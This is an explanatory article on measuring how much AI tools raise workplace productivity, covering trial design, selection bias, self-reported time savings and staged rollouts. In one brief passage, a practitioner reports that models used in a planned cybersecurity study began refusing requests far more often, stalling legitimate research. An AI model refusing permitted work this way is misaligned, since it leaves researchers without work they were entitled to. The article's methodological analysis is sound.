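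The practitioners suggested monitoring the control group and removing people who break the rules. Monitoring takes a lot of work if people have to do it. For the first METR trial, researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. Removing people who break the rules could also bias the results, because they may differ from the rest of the group.

Suppose the support company's assistant helps a team close 6 more cases a day. All 50 hybrid teams use it and average 126. The 50 human-only teams would average 120 without AI, but the ten weakest, which would average 105, secretly use a chatbot that also adds 6 cases a day.

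| What the company does with the ten teams | Control group's average | Apparent lift |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them in the control group | 121.2 | 4.8 |
| Removes them from the data | 123.75 | 2.25 |

Keeping the ten teams makes the estimate too low, but removing them makes it much worse because the control group loses its weakest members. The best solution is to keep them and use the formula for the effect on compliers, which gives the true figure of 4.8/(1 − 0.2) = 6.

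That correction requires an accurate count of the control teams that used AI. The practitioners proposed an *amnesty period* after the trial, in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty. They intended to exclude those people's data, but the admissions are more useful for the correction. An amnesty needs almost no extra resources, though some participants may not admit to using AI because they don't trust the promise or don't realise that a tool they used contained it.

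Researchers can also keep the control group from using AI by handing out restricted laptops or blocking AI sites on the network. Both groups should get the same kind of laptop, or the trial will partly measure the effect of an unfamiliar machine. Participants may still use AI on their phones, so this works best in a supervised room, though work there is less like ordinary office work.

A prize for the best work makes people try harder, as they would in a real job, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. METR paid developers by the hour, which avoids this problem because they earned nothing extra by finishing sooner. But hourly pay may also remove some of the usual pressure to work fast.

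### When the AI changes during the trial

People who take part in an AI trial in March may get a different product from those who take part in May, even under the same name. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about planning a cybersecurity study with models that could run code and install software. The models later began to refuse requests far more often, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version.

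If an update halfway through the support company's trial raised the lift from 4 cases to 8, the trial's estimate would be about 6, too high for the old version and too low for the new one. The comparison between the arms would still be fair if every hybrid team got the update on the same day. If some got it earlier than others, comparisons among hybrid teams, such as between two ways of using the assistant, could also be biased.

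The remedy is to *pin* the version, meaning the provider agrees to keep one unchanged copy of the model, with the same settings and safety filters, until the trial ends. But that model may no longer be on sale when the results appear. A company that subscribes to an assistant will receive its updates, so it may prefer to test the changing product and record the date of every update.

### Uneven skill and expectations

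People's skill with AI varies and keeps changing. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI, but the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (2026), Brosch, Langer and colleagues randomly gave AI access to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools. AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond the apprentices' training. Consistent with the practitioner's view, its effects were generally larger for those with above-average knowledge of AI.

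Researchers can measure participants' skill with AI beforehand. They can also recruit only skilled users or train everyone, but then the result doesn't show how untrained staff would do. Researchers can be too quick to blame a disappointing result on lack of practice. Only 44% of the developers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before, but Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

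How skilled the participants should be depends on the decision the trial will inform. Another practitioner pointed out that a safety trial often measures how well people use a model today, but the developer wants to know how well they would use it a few years after its release. A trial with novices could therefore give false reassurance.

Expectations are harder to deal with, because participants can see whether they have AI. A person who expects it to help may work with more enthusiasm or trust it too readily, as the developers in METR's study seem to have done. Blind grading doesn't change how participants behave. This may not matter much to an employer, whose staff will also have expectations after it buys the AI. It matters more to a researcher who wants to attribute the whole difference between the groups to the model's abilities.

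### Fixed tasks and short sessions

In its planned experiments, METR aims to make working without AI more bearable. If researchers choose the tasks, participants can't hold back the ones they would hate to do by hand. Fewer people should refuse to take part if the session is short and well paid. Detecting an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations would take 196 people, and paying them $150 an hour for an eight-hour session would cost about $235,000.

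METR also considered randomly assigning each developer to work with or without AI, instead of randomizing each task. Developers would have less reason to pick their tasks strategically, but more might refuse to take part, since half of them would have to give up AI for the entire trial. The trial would also be less sensitive. With 57 developers split into two groups, the smallest improvement it could reliably detect would be about 0.74 standard deviations, unless METR adjusted for differences in the developers' earlier work.

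A fixed task may differ from people's normal work. The well-known "55.8% faster" result for GitHub Copilot came from a trial in which developers wrote a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues object that most software work is unlike this task, and that the models' training data probably contained many similar programs, which may have favoured the AI.

A small study with more realistic tasks, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), measured how long it takes to reproduce a result from a published paper using the original code and data. The 20 papers came from machine learning and social science. Each of five people attempted ten of them, five by hand and five with Codex CLI, an agent that ran on GPT-5.4. The researchers randomised the papers and their order, and capped each session at three hours. People working by hand could search the web but couldn't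 use chatbots or AI summaries in search results.

Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.7. The true ratio is probably higher than 2.11, because the three-hour limit cut short five of the 25 manual sessions and none of the 25 agent sessions.

All five participants co-wrote the paper. This probably helped the control group function, since people running a study have good reason to follow its rules and finish its dull tasks. But they also knew what the study was testing and could have worked harder in one condition without meaning to. The study didn't check whether the reproductions were correct, so it measured only speed. It would also be unwise to generalise much from five people who all have master's degrees in data science.

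In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did everything after the person started it. The measured speed is therefore close to that of the agent working alone, and the study had no AI-only arm to measure what the people added. Session length may also understate the benefit to an employer, because a person with nothing to do for an hour can work on something else.

### Last year's AI as the control

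If people refuse to work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model.

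People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR reports as a speed-up of 1.8 times (8/4.4). Limiting active human time avoids the earlier problem of counting hours when an agent works by itself. But the figure describes only one point on the curve, and the speed-up might be larger or smaller at an easier target. One programming task also can't represent a researcher's whole job.

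With this design, researchers may also be able to keep expectations similar in both arms by presenting both models in the same interface and hiding which one each participant has. They cannot hide the assignment when one arm has no AI.

But a trial with an older model as the control no longer measures the lift from AI as such. To get that, researchers would have to multiply two ratios:

speed-up over no AI = speed-up over the older model × the older model's speed-up over no AI

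The pilot's ratio of 1.8 compares people's speed with Fable 5 to their speed with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much faster they are with Fable 5 than without AI. If Opus 4.6 had slowed people down on this task as much as the AI of early 2025 slowed METR's developers, they would have worked at 1/1.19 = 0.84 times their speed without AI, and Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast as without AI. If Opus 4.6 had doubled their speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. Taking the missing comparison between Opus 4.6 and no AI from an older trial would help only if the tasks and people were similar, and people who have stopped working by hand may have become slower at it.

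A company deciding only whether to upgrade can compare the new model with the old one, but a company that wants to know how much an outage would reduce its performance also needs a comparison with no AI. In safety testing, using an older model as the control could be dangerous. Suppose a developer worries only when a test shows that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a harmful task by 5 percentage points. If each new model is tested against the last one and adds 3 points, five models could add 15 points without any test reaching the threshold. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this the "boiling frog" problem.

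Randomly assigning models or tasks would not show how much AI speeds up an entire laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to estimate this without a control group. Because there was no equivalent company working without AI, METR had to compare Anthropic with its own past and judge how much of the change had other causes. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

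## Why do comparisons of AI users with non-users mislead?

A company that doesn't run a trial can still compare the staff who use an AI assistant with those who don't. This comparison takes little work because the usage logs already exist, but its error can be larger than the assistant's effect.

Suppose the support company also has 100 small phone teams. Without AI, 50 strong teams close 60 cases a day each, and 50 weak teams close 40 each. The company lets each team decide whether to use an assistant that adds 5 cases a day to any team's output. The table shows the results if 80% of the strong teams and 20% of the weak ones adopt it, and if those percentages are reversed.

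| | Strong teams adopt more | Weak teams adopt more |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 40 strong (65 cases), 10 weak (45) | 10 strong (65 cases), 40 weak (45) |
| Non-adopters | 10 strong (60 cases), 40 weak (40) | 40 strong (60 cases), 10 weak (40) |
| Adopters' average | 61 | 49 |
| Non-adopters' average | 44 | 56 |
| Apparent lift | +17 | −7 |
| True lift | +5 | +5 |

In the first case, the adopters would have averaged 56 cases without the assistant, 12 more than the non-adopters. The gap of 17 is therefore 5 cases of lift and 12 of selection bias. In the second case, the bias is −12, so a useful assistant appears harmful. That could happen if managers offered the assistant mainly to struggling teams, or if strong teams saw no need for it.

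As with spillover, adding more teams would make either estimate more precise but no less wrong.

Adopters can differ greatly from other workers even before they start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured output at a software company by counting *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before merging. Before they adopted AI tools, the early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations (SD) more pull requests than other developers. If that gap had persisted, comparing users with non-users would have made a useless tool appear to have an effect of nearly 2 SD.

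At Microsoft, busy engineers were also more likely to take up a new AI tool. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed the company's introduction of Copilot CLI, an agent that engineers control by typing commands. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none, and 31% higher odds of continuing to use it. The odds of trying it were also about three times as high when over a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had recently used it. Users and non-users may therefore differ in where in the company they work as well as in how much they produce.

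Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do differ from those that don't. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which covers 5,414 multinational firms, found that early adopters of AI were hiring more workers each month before GitHub Copilot existed. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that US public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise are larger, more valuable and more research-intensive than those that didn't. Faster growth at firms with AI is therefore weak evidence that AI made them grow.

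### People choose the tasks as well

The company could instead compare cases that the same person handled with and without AI. This removes the differences between people, but people don't choose at random which cases to give the AI.

Suppose half the cases are easy and take 10 minutes, half are hard and take 40, and the assistant saves no time on either. If staff use it for 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones, cases with AI take 16 minutes on average and cases without it take 34, so the assistant appears to halve the time. If staff instead used it only when they were stuck, it would appear to slow them down.

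The company that He and colleagues studied labelled pull requests created by AI. The researchers treat any difference between labelled and unlabelled pull requests as only a correlation, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. They base their main estimates on when each developer started using AI.

### Before and after

Comparing each team with its own past removes any permanent difference between teams, but it counts the effects of everything else that changed as part of the assistant's effect. Suppose all the phone teams get the assistant in January, and their average rises from 50 cases a day to 60. If a training course added 2 cases, new staff added 2 and the end of the Christmas rush added 1, the assistant added only 5 of the 10 extra cases.

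In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company in He and colleagues' study set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the company had nearly done so. But the announcement reached everyone at once, so nobody can separate its effect from those of other company-wide changes.

He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when developers started, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as they used the tools more. That gain is large, but only about half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. The true effect could be smaller, because developers chose when to start and may have done so as their workload was growing. It could also be larger, because the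 comparison with coworkers removes any benefit of AI that non-users shared.

New staff cause a similar problem because they usually produce more as they settle in. Murphy-Hill and colleagues excluded engineers who first used the tools within their first six months at Microsoft when comparing gains by length of service. They still distrusted the large gain among the remaining first-year engineers, some of whom may still have been settling in.

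How a company chooses which teams get the AI can also create a false improvement. Suppose the phone teams average 50 cases, and their results in successive quarters correlate at 0.7. A team that averages 35 in one quarter probably had some bad luck as well as real weaknesses. Its expected result in the next quarter is 50 − 0.7 × 15 = 39.5, a recovery of 4.5 cases without any help from the AI. This is called *regression to the mean*. If the company gives the assistant to its worst teams after a bad quarter, it will see this recovery on top of the true lift of 5. If it rewards its best teams with the assistant after a good quarter, their expected decline will hide most of the lift.

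### Heavy users and light users

Many companies sort their staff by how much they use AI. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) describes Microsoft's five tiers: non-user, low, novice, habitual and power. Habitual users have used Copilot in at least nine of the past 12 weeks, and power users also average at least 15 Copilot actions a week. A manager with a dashboard showing these tiers will want to see whether the power users perform better.

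Teams that use an AI assistant more may outperform other teams even if the assistant is useless. Suppose every phone team consults the assistant once for every ten cases and gets nothing from it. Strong teams that close 60 cases a day will consult it six times, while weak teams that close 40 will consult it four times. The heavier users will close 50% more cases, but only because teams that handle more cases have more occasions to consult the assistant.

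The problem remains even in a randomised trial if the analyst groups people by use afterwards. In one such trial, Microsoft reported that Copilot reduced email by an average of six messages a week, and by 18 among heavy users. Microsoft concluded that people get more value from AI as they make it a daily habit. That may be true, but the trial doesn't establish it, because it randomised only who got Copilot, not how much they used it. People who receive a lot of email have more reason to use Copilot and more messages to cut. Use also varies between workplaces. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, workers given Copilot used it in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest.

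A Microsoft Research study of Microsoft 365 logs has the same weakness. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use workplace AI*, people who used the AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks took 21.2% more actions in productivity applications and 7.1% more communication actions. These are *difference-in-differences* estimates, which compare changes over time between groups. The method removes the effects of permanent differences between people, such as heavy users always having edited more documents, and of changes that affected everyone equally, such as a holiday.

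The comparison can't rule out a change that affected only the heavy users. Someone who has to write a long report in week five will edit more documents and probably ask Copilot for more help. Grouping people by their use over the whole period therefore tends to place those whose workload has grown among the heavy users. The threshold for heavy use is 100 uses in 20 weeks, or one per working day, which isn't very high.

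In the randomised trial by Dillon and colleagues, by contrast, workers with access to Copilot spent less time on email, and Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week on email* reports that the study's 2026 version found no clear change in how many tasks people did. Both sets of results could be right, because people might send more messages in less time. But every kind of activity would also be likely to rise if the heavy users simply had more work.

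### When the tool creates the activity

An action in a log isn't necessarily useful work. If a user has to correct a document that Copilot drafted, the corrections may count as extra productivity actions. The support company would have the same problem if it counted messages sent to customers, since an assistant that writes unclear replies would increase the number of messages.

Pull requests are closer to finished work, but they also create work for reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so that measure showed no fall in quality. But the count of merged pull requests included the extra output without accounting for the extra reviewing.

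Usage counts become even less reliable when staff have to meet a target. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025. In the first month, only 14.8% tried it. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined them about 2% of monthly pay if they did so repeatedly. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once.

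Much of this use seems to have been for show. Gong and colleagues could read every query, and found that 31% either repeated one the employee had already submitted that month or were unrelated to work. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5% submitted more than 220. Employees also rushed to meet the deadline, with each of the last working days of the month accounting for 7–8% of its queries, compared with about 3% for each day in the first half.

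In July, headquarters lowered the target to 100, but local branches introduced the change at different times, and some never did. Gong and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect of the lower target. Employees submitted about 29 fewer queries a month, a fall of 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the reduction. Sales per salesperson rose by about 7%, an improvement that query counts alone would not have shown.

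The sales figure is less certain than the others, because it comes from only eight branches and nobody randomly assigned the dates. It also measures the effect of a lower target, not of AI. The figures for queries are enough to show that once a company has ordered its staff to raise a count, it shouldn't use that count as evidence of benefit.

### Asking staff how much time they save

A company without good records can ask its staff, as governments have often done. The UK's Government Digital Service ran a Copilot pilot with 20,000 government employees in 12 departments and agencies from September to December 2024, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. The best-known result is a saving of 26 minutes a day.

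Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report* correctly describes the time saving as what staff "reported saving". Other accounts drop that qualification. IDM wrote that civil servants "saved" 26 minutes, and Microsoft described the result as 26 minutes a day less time on administration and more time "delivering what matters". The pilot's participants may well have saved time, but they couldn't observe how long the same work would have taken them without AI.

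Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, so a small error in people's estimates could account for all of it. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 39 percentage points, and an error one-sixth as large would be enough for the officials to report this saving even if Copilot had saved them no time. The pilot also found that 82% of users wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot, but that doesn't show that Copilot made them faster.

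A second UK pilot, at the Department for Work and Pensions, ran for six months with 3,549 staff. In *Copilot trial*, Markson (2026) reports a saving of 19 minutes a day and better-quality work according to 73% of participants. The two pilots had broadly similar results, but that doesn't make either figure much more reliable, because people in both could have made the same mistake.

Surveys of continuing users have a further bias, because dissatisfied people stop using the tool. In a Microsoft survey, the share of Copilot users who said they were more productive was 67% after six weeks of use, 70% after ten weeks and 75% after more than ten. This could mean that people learn to use Copilot better, but the share can also rise without anyone changing their mind. If 100 people try Copilot, 67 find it helpful and 11 of the other 33 give up, then 67 of the remaining 89 users, or 75%, will say that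 it helps.

People's opinions of an AI tool can also fall once they use it. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026), a study at a US state transport department, staff rated Copilot significantly less useful after trying it than they had expected. A survey's result may therefore depend on when the company runs it.

### METR's survey and its doubts

In a more careful survey, published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

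The gap between speed and value arises partly because AI changes which tasks people do. In METR's example, a researcher spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Doing the whole week's work without AI would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher seems to be working 3.9 times as fast. But the researcher would probably never have built the website without AI, and it may be worth very little.

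METR acknowledges that its survey sample may contain too many people with strong views on AI, because it recruited whoever it could reach and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively attributes this to their knowing how badly participants in its earlier trial had misjudged their own speed, but it says they may also have overcorrected or had different work.

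METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by only two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated. It was suspicious of two others and lacked enough information about another two. It thought the seventh probably did have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that this increased the quantity of work more than its value.

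Most answers were broadly consistent, and METR removed only ten of the original 359 respondents for poor-quality data. But a person who overestimates the benefit of AI will tend to do so on every question, so consistent answers can still be wrong. METR suggests that companies ask managers or productivity researchers instead of individual users. Managers may be less attached to the tools, but they can't see how the same work would have gone without AI either.

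### What only observational data can cover

Still, some questions are very hard to answer with a trial. Researchers can't easily assign AI to some multinational firms and withhold it from others, so *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* used differences in when firms reviewed and adopted Copilot. Logs also cover far more activity than a trial can. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) used about 5.5 million sessions to examine what people do with Copilot Chat at work. A company can use such data to choose which tasks to include in its trial.

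Observational studies can also last much longer than controlled trials. He and colleagues followed developers for 28 months. A one-month trial would have measured roughly the initial gain of 12% and missed the later growth and much of the pressure on reviewers.

Logs record people doing their normal work, including those who would refuse to join a trial. METR's second trial lost such people. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, argue that a trial was no longer feasible at Microsoft. Taking Copilot away from a random group of engineers would have disrupted their work and driven some to other tools. The trial would also have measured the harm from losing a familiar tool, which may differ from the benefit of getting it.

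### What adjustment can repair

If the company knows how the users differ from the non-users, it can correct for the difference. In the phone team example, it could compare strong adopters with strong non-adopters (65 and 60 cases) and weak adopters with weak non-adopters (45 and 40). Both comparisons give the true lift of 5 cases.

The correction depends on measuring team strength accurately, though. Suppose the company uses an old performance review to classify teams and puts one in five in the wrong group. The "strong" group then contains some weak teams, most of which didn't adopt the assistant, and the "weak" group contains some strong teams, most of which did. Within each group, adopters still lead by about 14 cases, so adjusting for the review removes only about a quarter of the bias.

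Heilman and colleagues compared each engineer's output in different weeks, so they didn't need to measure engineers' ability. They used 43 weeks of data from 2025 on 16,223 Microsoft engineers. Their model also adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given week and for the hours each engineer spent in coding software and web browsers. In the weeks when engineers used GitHub Copilot most, they completed 40.5% more pull requests than in weeks when they didn't use it.

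Holding coding hours constant prevents a busy week from being mistaken for an effect of Copilot. But if Copilot saves engineers time that they then spend on something else, the estimate leaves out that benefit.

Heilman and colleagues then looked for signs of remaining bias. An engineer's use of Copilot in Word or Excel hardly predicted more pull requests, as it might have if engineers were simply more energetic in some weeks. An engineer's use of GitHub Copilot also barely predicted teammates' output, which makes a shared deadline an unlikely explanation. The increase was largest for pull requests that changed at least seven files, so engineers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

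Another of their tests is more ambiguous. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy Copilot use. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that the engineers weren't writing more code by neglecting reviews. But those weeks may have been unusually productive for some other reason, since a tool for writing code doesn't obviously help people review it.

The measure of use is another reason for doubt, because it included the suggestions that Copilot made. An engineer who writes more code in an hour will probably receive more suggestions, even if they are useless. Measuring use by the number of days on which engineers used Copilot gave an even larger increase of 54%, but that measure partly reflects how many days they spent coding.

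Murphy-Hill and colleagues used the output of engineers who never used Copilot CLI or Claude Code to predict what adopters would have produced without these tools. They estimated that the tools raised adopters' output by 24% (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the tools had arrived three months earlier, and the estimated gain was −1.1%, reassuringly close to zero. But this check can't detect a change that happened to adopters when the tools were actually introduced, such as a move to a busier project.

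*Sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to change the conclusion. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may have had easier tasks in weeks of heavy Copilot use. Suppose engineers complete twice as many pull requests in an easy week as in other weeks, and that 20% of the weeks without Copilot were easy, compared with 40% of the heavy-use weeks. This difference alone would raise output in the heavy-use weeks by about 17% (1.4/1.2), and the increase attributable to Copilot would fall from 40.5% to about 20%. Easy tasks would explain the whole increase if about 69% of the heavy-use weeks were easy.

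The second scenario seems much less likely than the first, so the analysis suggests that Copilot helped but doesn't establish by how much. A company with similar data could narrow the range by having experienced engineers rate the difficulty of a random sample of tasks, without telling them how much AI anyone had used that week.

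## What can be learned from a company's own rollout?

Companies seldom give everyone a new tool on the same day, because licences cost money, trainers have limited time, and the IT department wants to find faults while few people depend on the tool. For weeks or months, some teams have the assistant while similar teams wait for it and can serve as a control group. Nobody has to give up a tool they already rely on, a requirement that kept developers out of METR's second trial. Paskov and colleagues list phased rollouts among the remedies for the problems their interviewees described.

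### Who gets the tool first?

How much a company learns from its rollout depends mainly on how it decides who waits for the AI assistant. The table ranks four ways of deciding, from most to least informative.

| Way of launching | What chance decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licences by lottery | Who gets the tool | Losers may get a licence anyway or use another AI |
| Random launch dates | When each team gets it | The control group shrinks and then disappears |
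| Random encouragement | Who gets an invitation or reminder | Needs a very large sample |
| Dates set by logistics | Nothing | Early teams may differ from late ones |

A company with more applicants than licences can assign the licences by lottery, and this needn't delay the launch for long. In the customer-service trial in *Generative AI in Action*, Alibaba withheld its assistant from the control group for four weeks and gave it to all its agents the next day.

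Choosing each team's launch date at random, as in a stepped-wedge trial, avoids selection bias just as well while some teams are still waiting for the tool. But if the last team gets it after three months, the company can't use the rollout to measure an effect that takes six months to appear.

When everyone already has access to the assistant, the company can still test it by inviting a random half of its teams to try it. Suppose the invitation raises the share of teams using the assistant from 40% to 60%, and the teams that respond handle 6 more cases a day because of it. The invited half will then average only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 more cases a day than the other half, and detecting that difference takes 25 times as many teams as detecting a difference of 6. The test also works only if the invitation affects results solely by increasing use, so it shouldn't include general advice on handling customers.

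Rollout dates set by logistics can still be informative if the order has nothing to do with performance, such as when trainers visit the nearest offices first. If managers choose which teams go first, the early teams may be stronger, keener or about to get easier work.

### Difference-in-differences, in four numbers

Say the support company launches its assistant in half of its offices in April, in an order that suits the trainers. The others get it in June. These are the average cases closed per team per day:

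| | March | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the assistant from April | 118 | 129 | +11 |
| Offices still waiting | 110 | 115 | +5 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 11 − 5 = 6 cases. Comparing the two groups in May alone would give 14, but the gap was already 8 in March. Comparing the April offices only with their own past would give 11, but the waiting offices gained 5 without any AI.

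The calculation relies on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the assistant, the April offices would have improved by the same 5 cases as the waiting offices. The two groups may start at different levels. Researchers cannot fully test the assumption because they cannot observe what the April offices would have done without the assistant.

The company can check whether the two groups followed the same trend before April. If they did, the assumption becomes more plausible, but the check can't detect something else that happened to the April offices in April, such as a software update that made their customers' problems easier to solve. It can also miss a real difference in trends. If the check has a standard error of 3 cases, it has only about a 17% chance of detecting a divergence of 3 cases, which would be half of the estimated lift.

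Trends can also be parallel in cases without being parallel in percentages. The waiting offices improved by about 4.5%. If the April offices had improved by the same percentage without the assistant, they would have reached 123.4 cases, and the lift would be 5.6 cases. The choice between cases and percentages matters more when the groups start further apart.

### Why different launch dates can mislead

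When teams get the tool on different dates, researchers often fit a single regression that accounts for permanent differences between teams and for changes that affect every team in a given month. This *two-way fixed effects* regression can give a badly wrong estimate if the tool's effect grows as people learn to use it.

Imagine two equally large groups of teams that would close 100 cases a day in every month without AI. The assistant adds 4 cases a day in a team's first month of use and 12 in its second.

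| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early teams | 100 | 104 (with AI) | 112 (with AI) |
| Late teams | 100 | 100 | 104 (with AI) |

The regression averages two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, the early teams gain 4 cases and the late teams gain none, which correctly gives +4. Between months 2 and 3, the late teams gain 4 while the early teams gain another 8, which gives −4. The average is zero, even though the assistant helped every team that had it, by 6.7 cases a month on average. The second comparison is wrong because it uses the early teams as a control group when they already have the assistant and are still getting better with it.

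Newer methods compare each team only with teams that don't have the tool yet. Here they would use the first comparison and give an estimate of 4 cases. They couldn't estimate the 12, because by month 3 every team has AI. To measure the gains, a company that expects its staff to keep improving has to keep some teams without the tool until most of the improvement has happened.

### A staged launch in customer support

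*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study of such a rollout. A large American software company gave some of its support agents a tool that suggested replies during chats with customers. The tool ran on GPT-3, and most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the tool.

Every agent needed three hours of training in a small group, and only two people could give it. The company also capped the number of users to save money. These limits made some agents wait for reasons unrelated to their work, but managers decided who attended which session.

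Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 problems per hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. That gap of nearly 50% overstates the tool's effect, because the agents who got the tool were already resolving 2.0 per hour before they had it. After adjusting only for month and location, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gain of 24%. The estimate falls to 15% when they compare each agent with their own past and allow for experience, since new agents improve quickly even without the tool.

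Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. The most skilled and experienced agents worked only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. Average customer satisfaction didn't change detectably.

Because the launch dates differed, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with four of the newer methods. The estimated gains ranged from 0.22 to 0.58 resolutions per hour (11% to 29%), compared with 0.30 from the usual regression. They call the results similar, and all the estimates are positive, but the highest is more than 2.5 times the lowest, and three of the four are well above 0.30. The tool very probably helped, but the usual regression's confidence interval of roughly 12% to 18% makes the size of the gain look more certain than it is. None of these methods would correct the estimate if managers had tended to choose agents who were about to improve.

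### Lotteries at Microsoft's customers

Microsoft at first let each customer buy only 300 licences for 365 Copilot, which made it easier to arrange a lottery. For the trial by Dillon and colleagues, each of the 66 firms agreed to distribute at least 50 licences at random and to recruit at least two workers per licence. The firms started on different dates between 2023 and 2024, but this didn't distort the result because the researchers compared workers who got Copilot with colleagues in the same lottery who didn't.

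Dillon and colleagues also used difference-in-differences, but only to make their estimates more precise, since the lottery had already dealt with selection bias. Subtracting earlier results reduces random variation if results before and after the launch have a correlation above 0.5, and increases it if the correlation is lower.

Many workers with a licence rarely used it, and some in the control group got one anyway, so the average saving of 1.3 hours a week on email understates the effect of regular use. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks because they won a licence in the lottery, the estimated saving is 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the average time spent on email before the trial. This estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time.

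Workers answered about as many email threads as before, so they probably did the same work in less time. They also gained 1.4 hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, though this partly reflects the same time savings. Copilot had no clear effect on the number of documents they completed.

Firms may have differed even though the study found no average effect on meetings. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that time in meetings fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at just as many. One firm may have used meeting summaries to cancel meetings while another moved more work into them. But testing each of 66 firms would produce about three significant results by chance, so a handful of them would be weak evidence that firms really differed.

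### Three rollouts to software developers

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials of GitHub Copilot at three companies. Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture gave a random subset of developers early access. An unnamed third company invited all its developers, on randomly chosen dates. The trials began in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot suggested code as developers typed but could not yet complete a task by itself.

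The companies designed and ran the trials, according to MIT Sloan, and the researchers analysed the data afterwards. This arrangement allowed a study of nearly 5,000 developers, but the researchers had to accept the companies' decisions. The control groups at Microsoft and Accenture eventually got GitHub Copilot too, which limited how long the comparison could last. Two of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

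The estimated gain of 26% is for developers who used Copilot, not for everyone who was offered it. Low use is one reason the interval around the estimate is wide. *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a preview of results from two of the companies, reported gains of 13–22% at Microsoft and 8–9% at Accenture, depending on the method, with caveats about low take-up at Microsoft and a reorganisation at Accenture. The final estimate is higher than both ranges, so 26% is a poor basis for a company's budget.

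Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. All these gains are in the number of tasks completed, which doesn't measure code quality.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

A company's own rollout can't show how AI affects pay across an economy. To study this, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, including accounting, software development and teaching.

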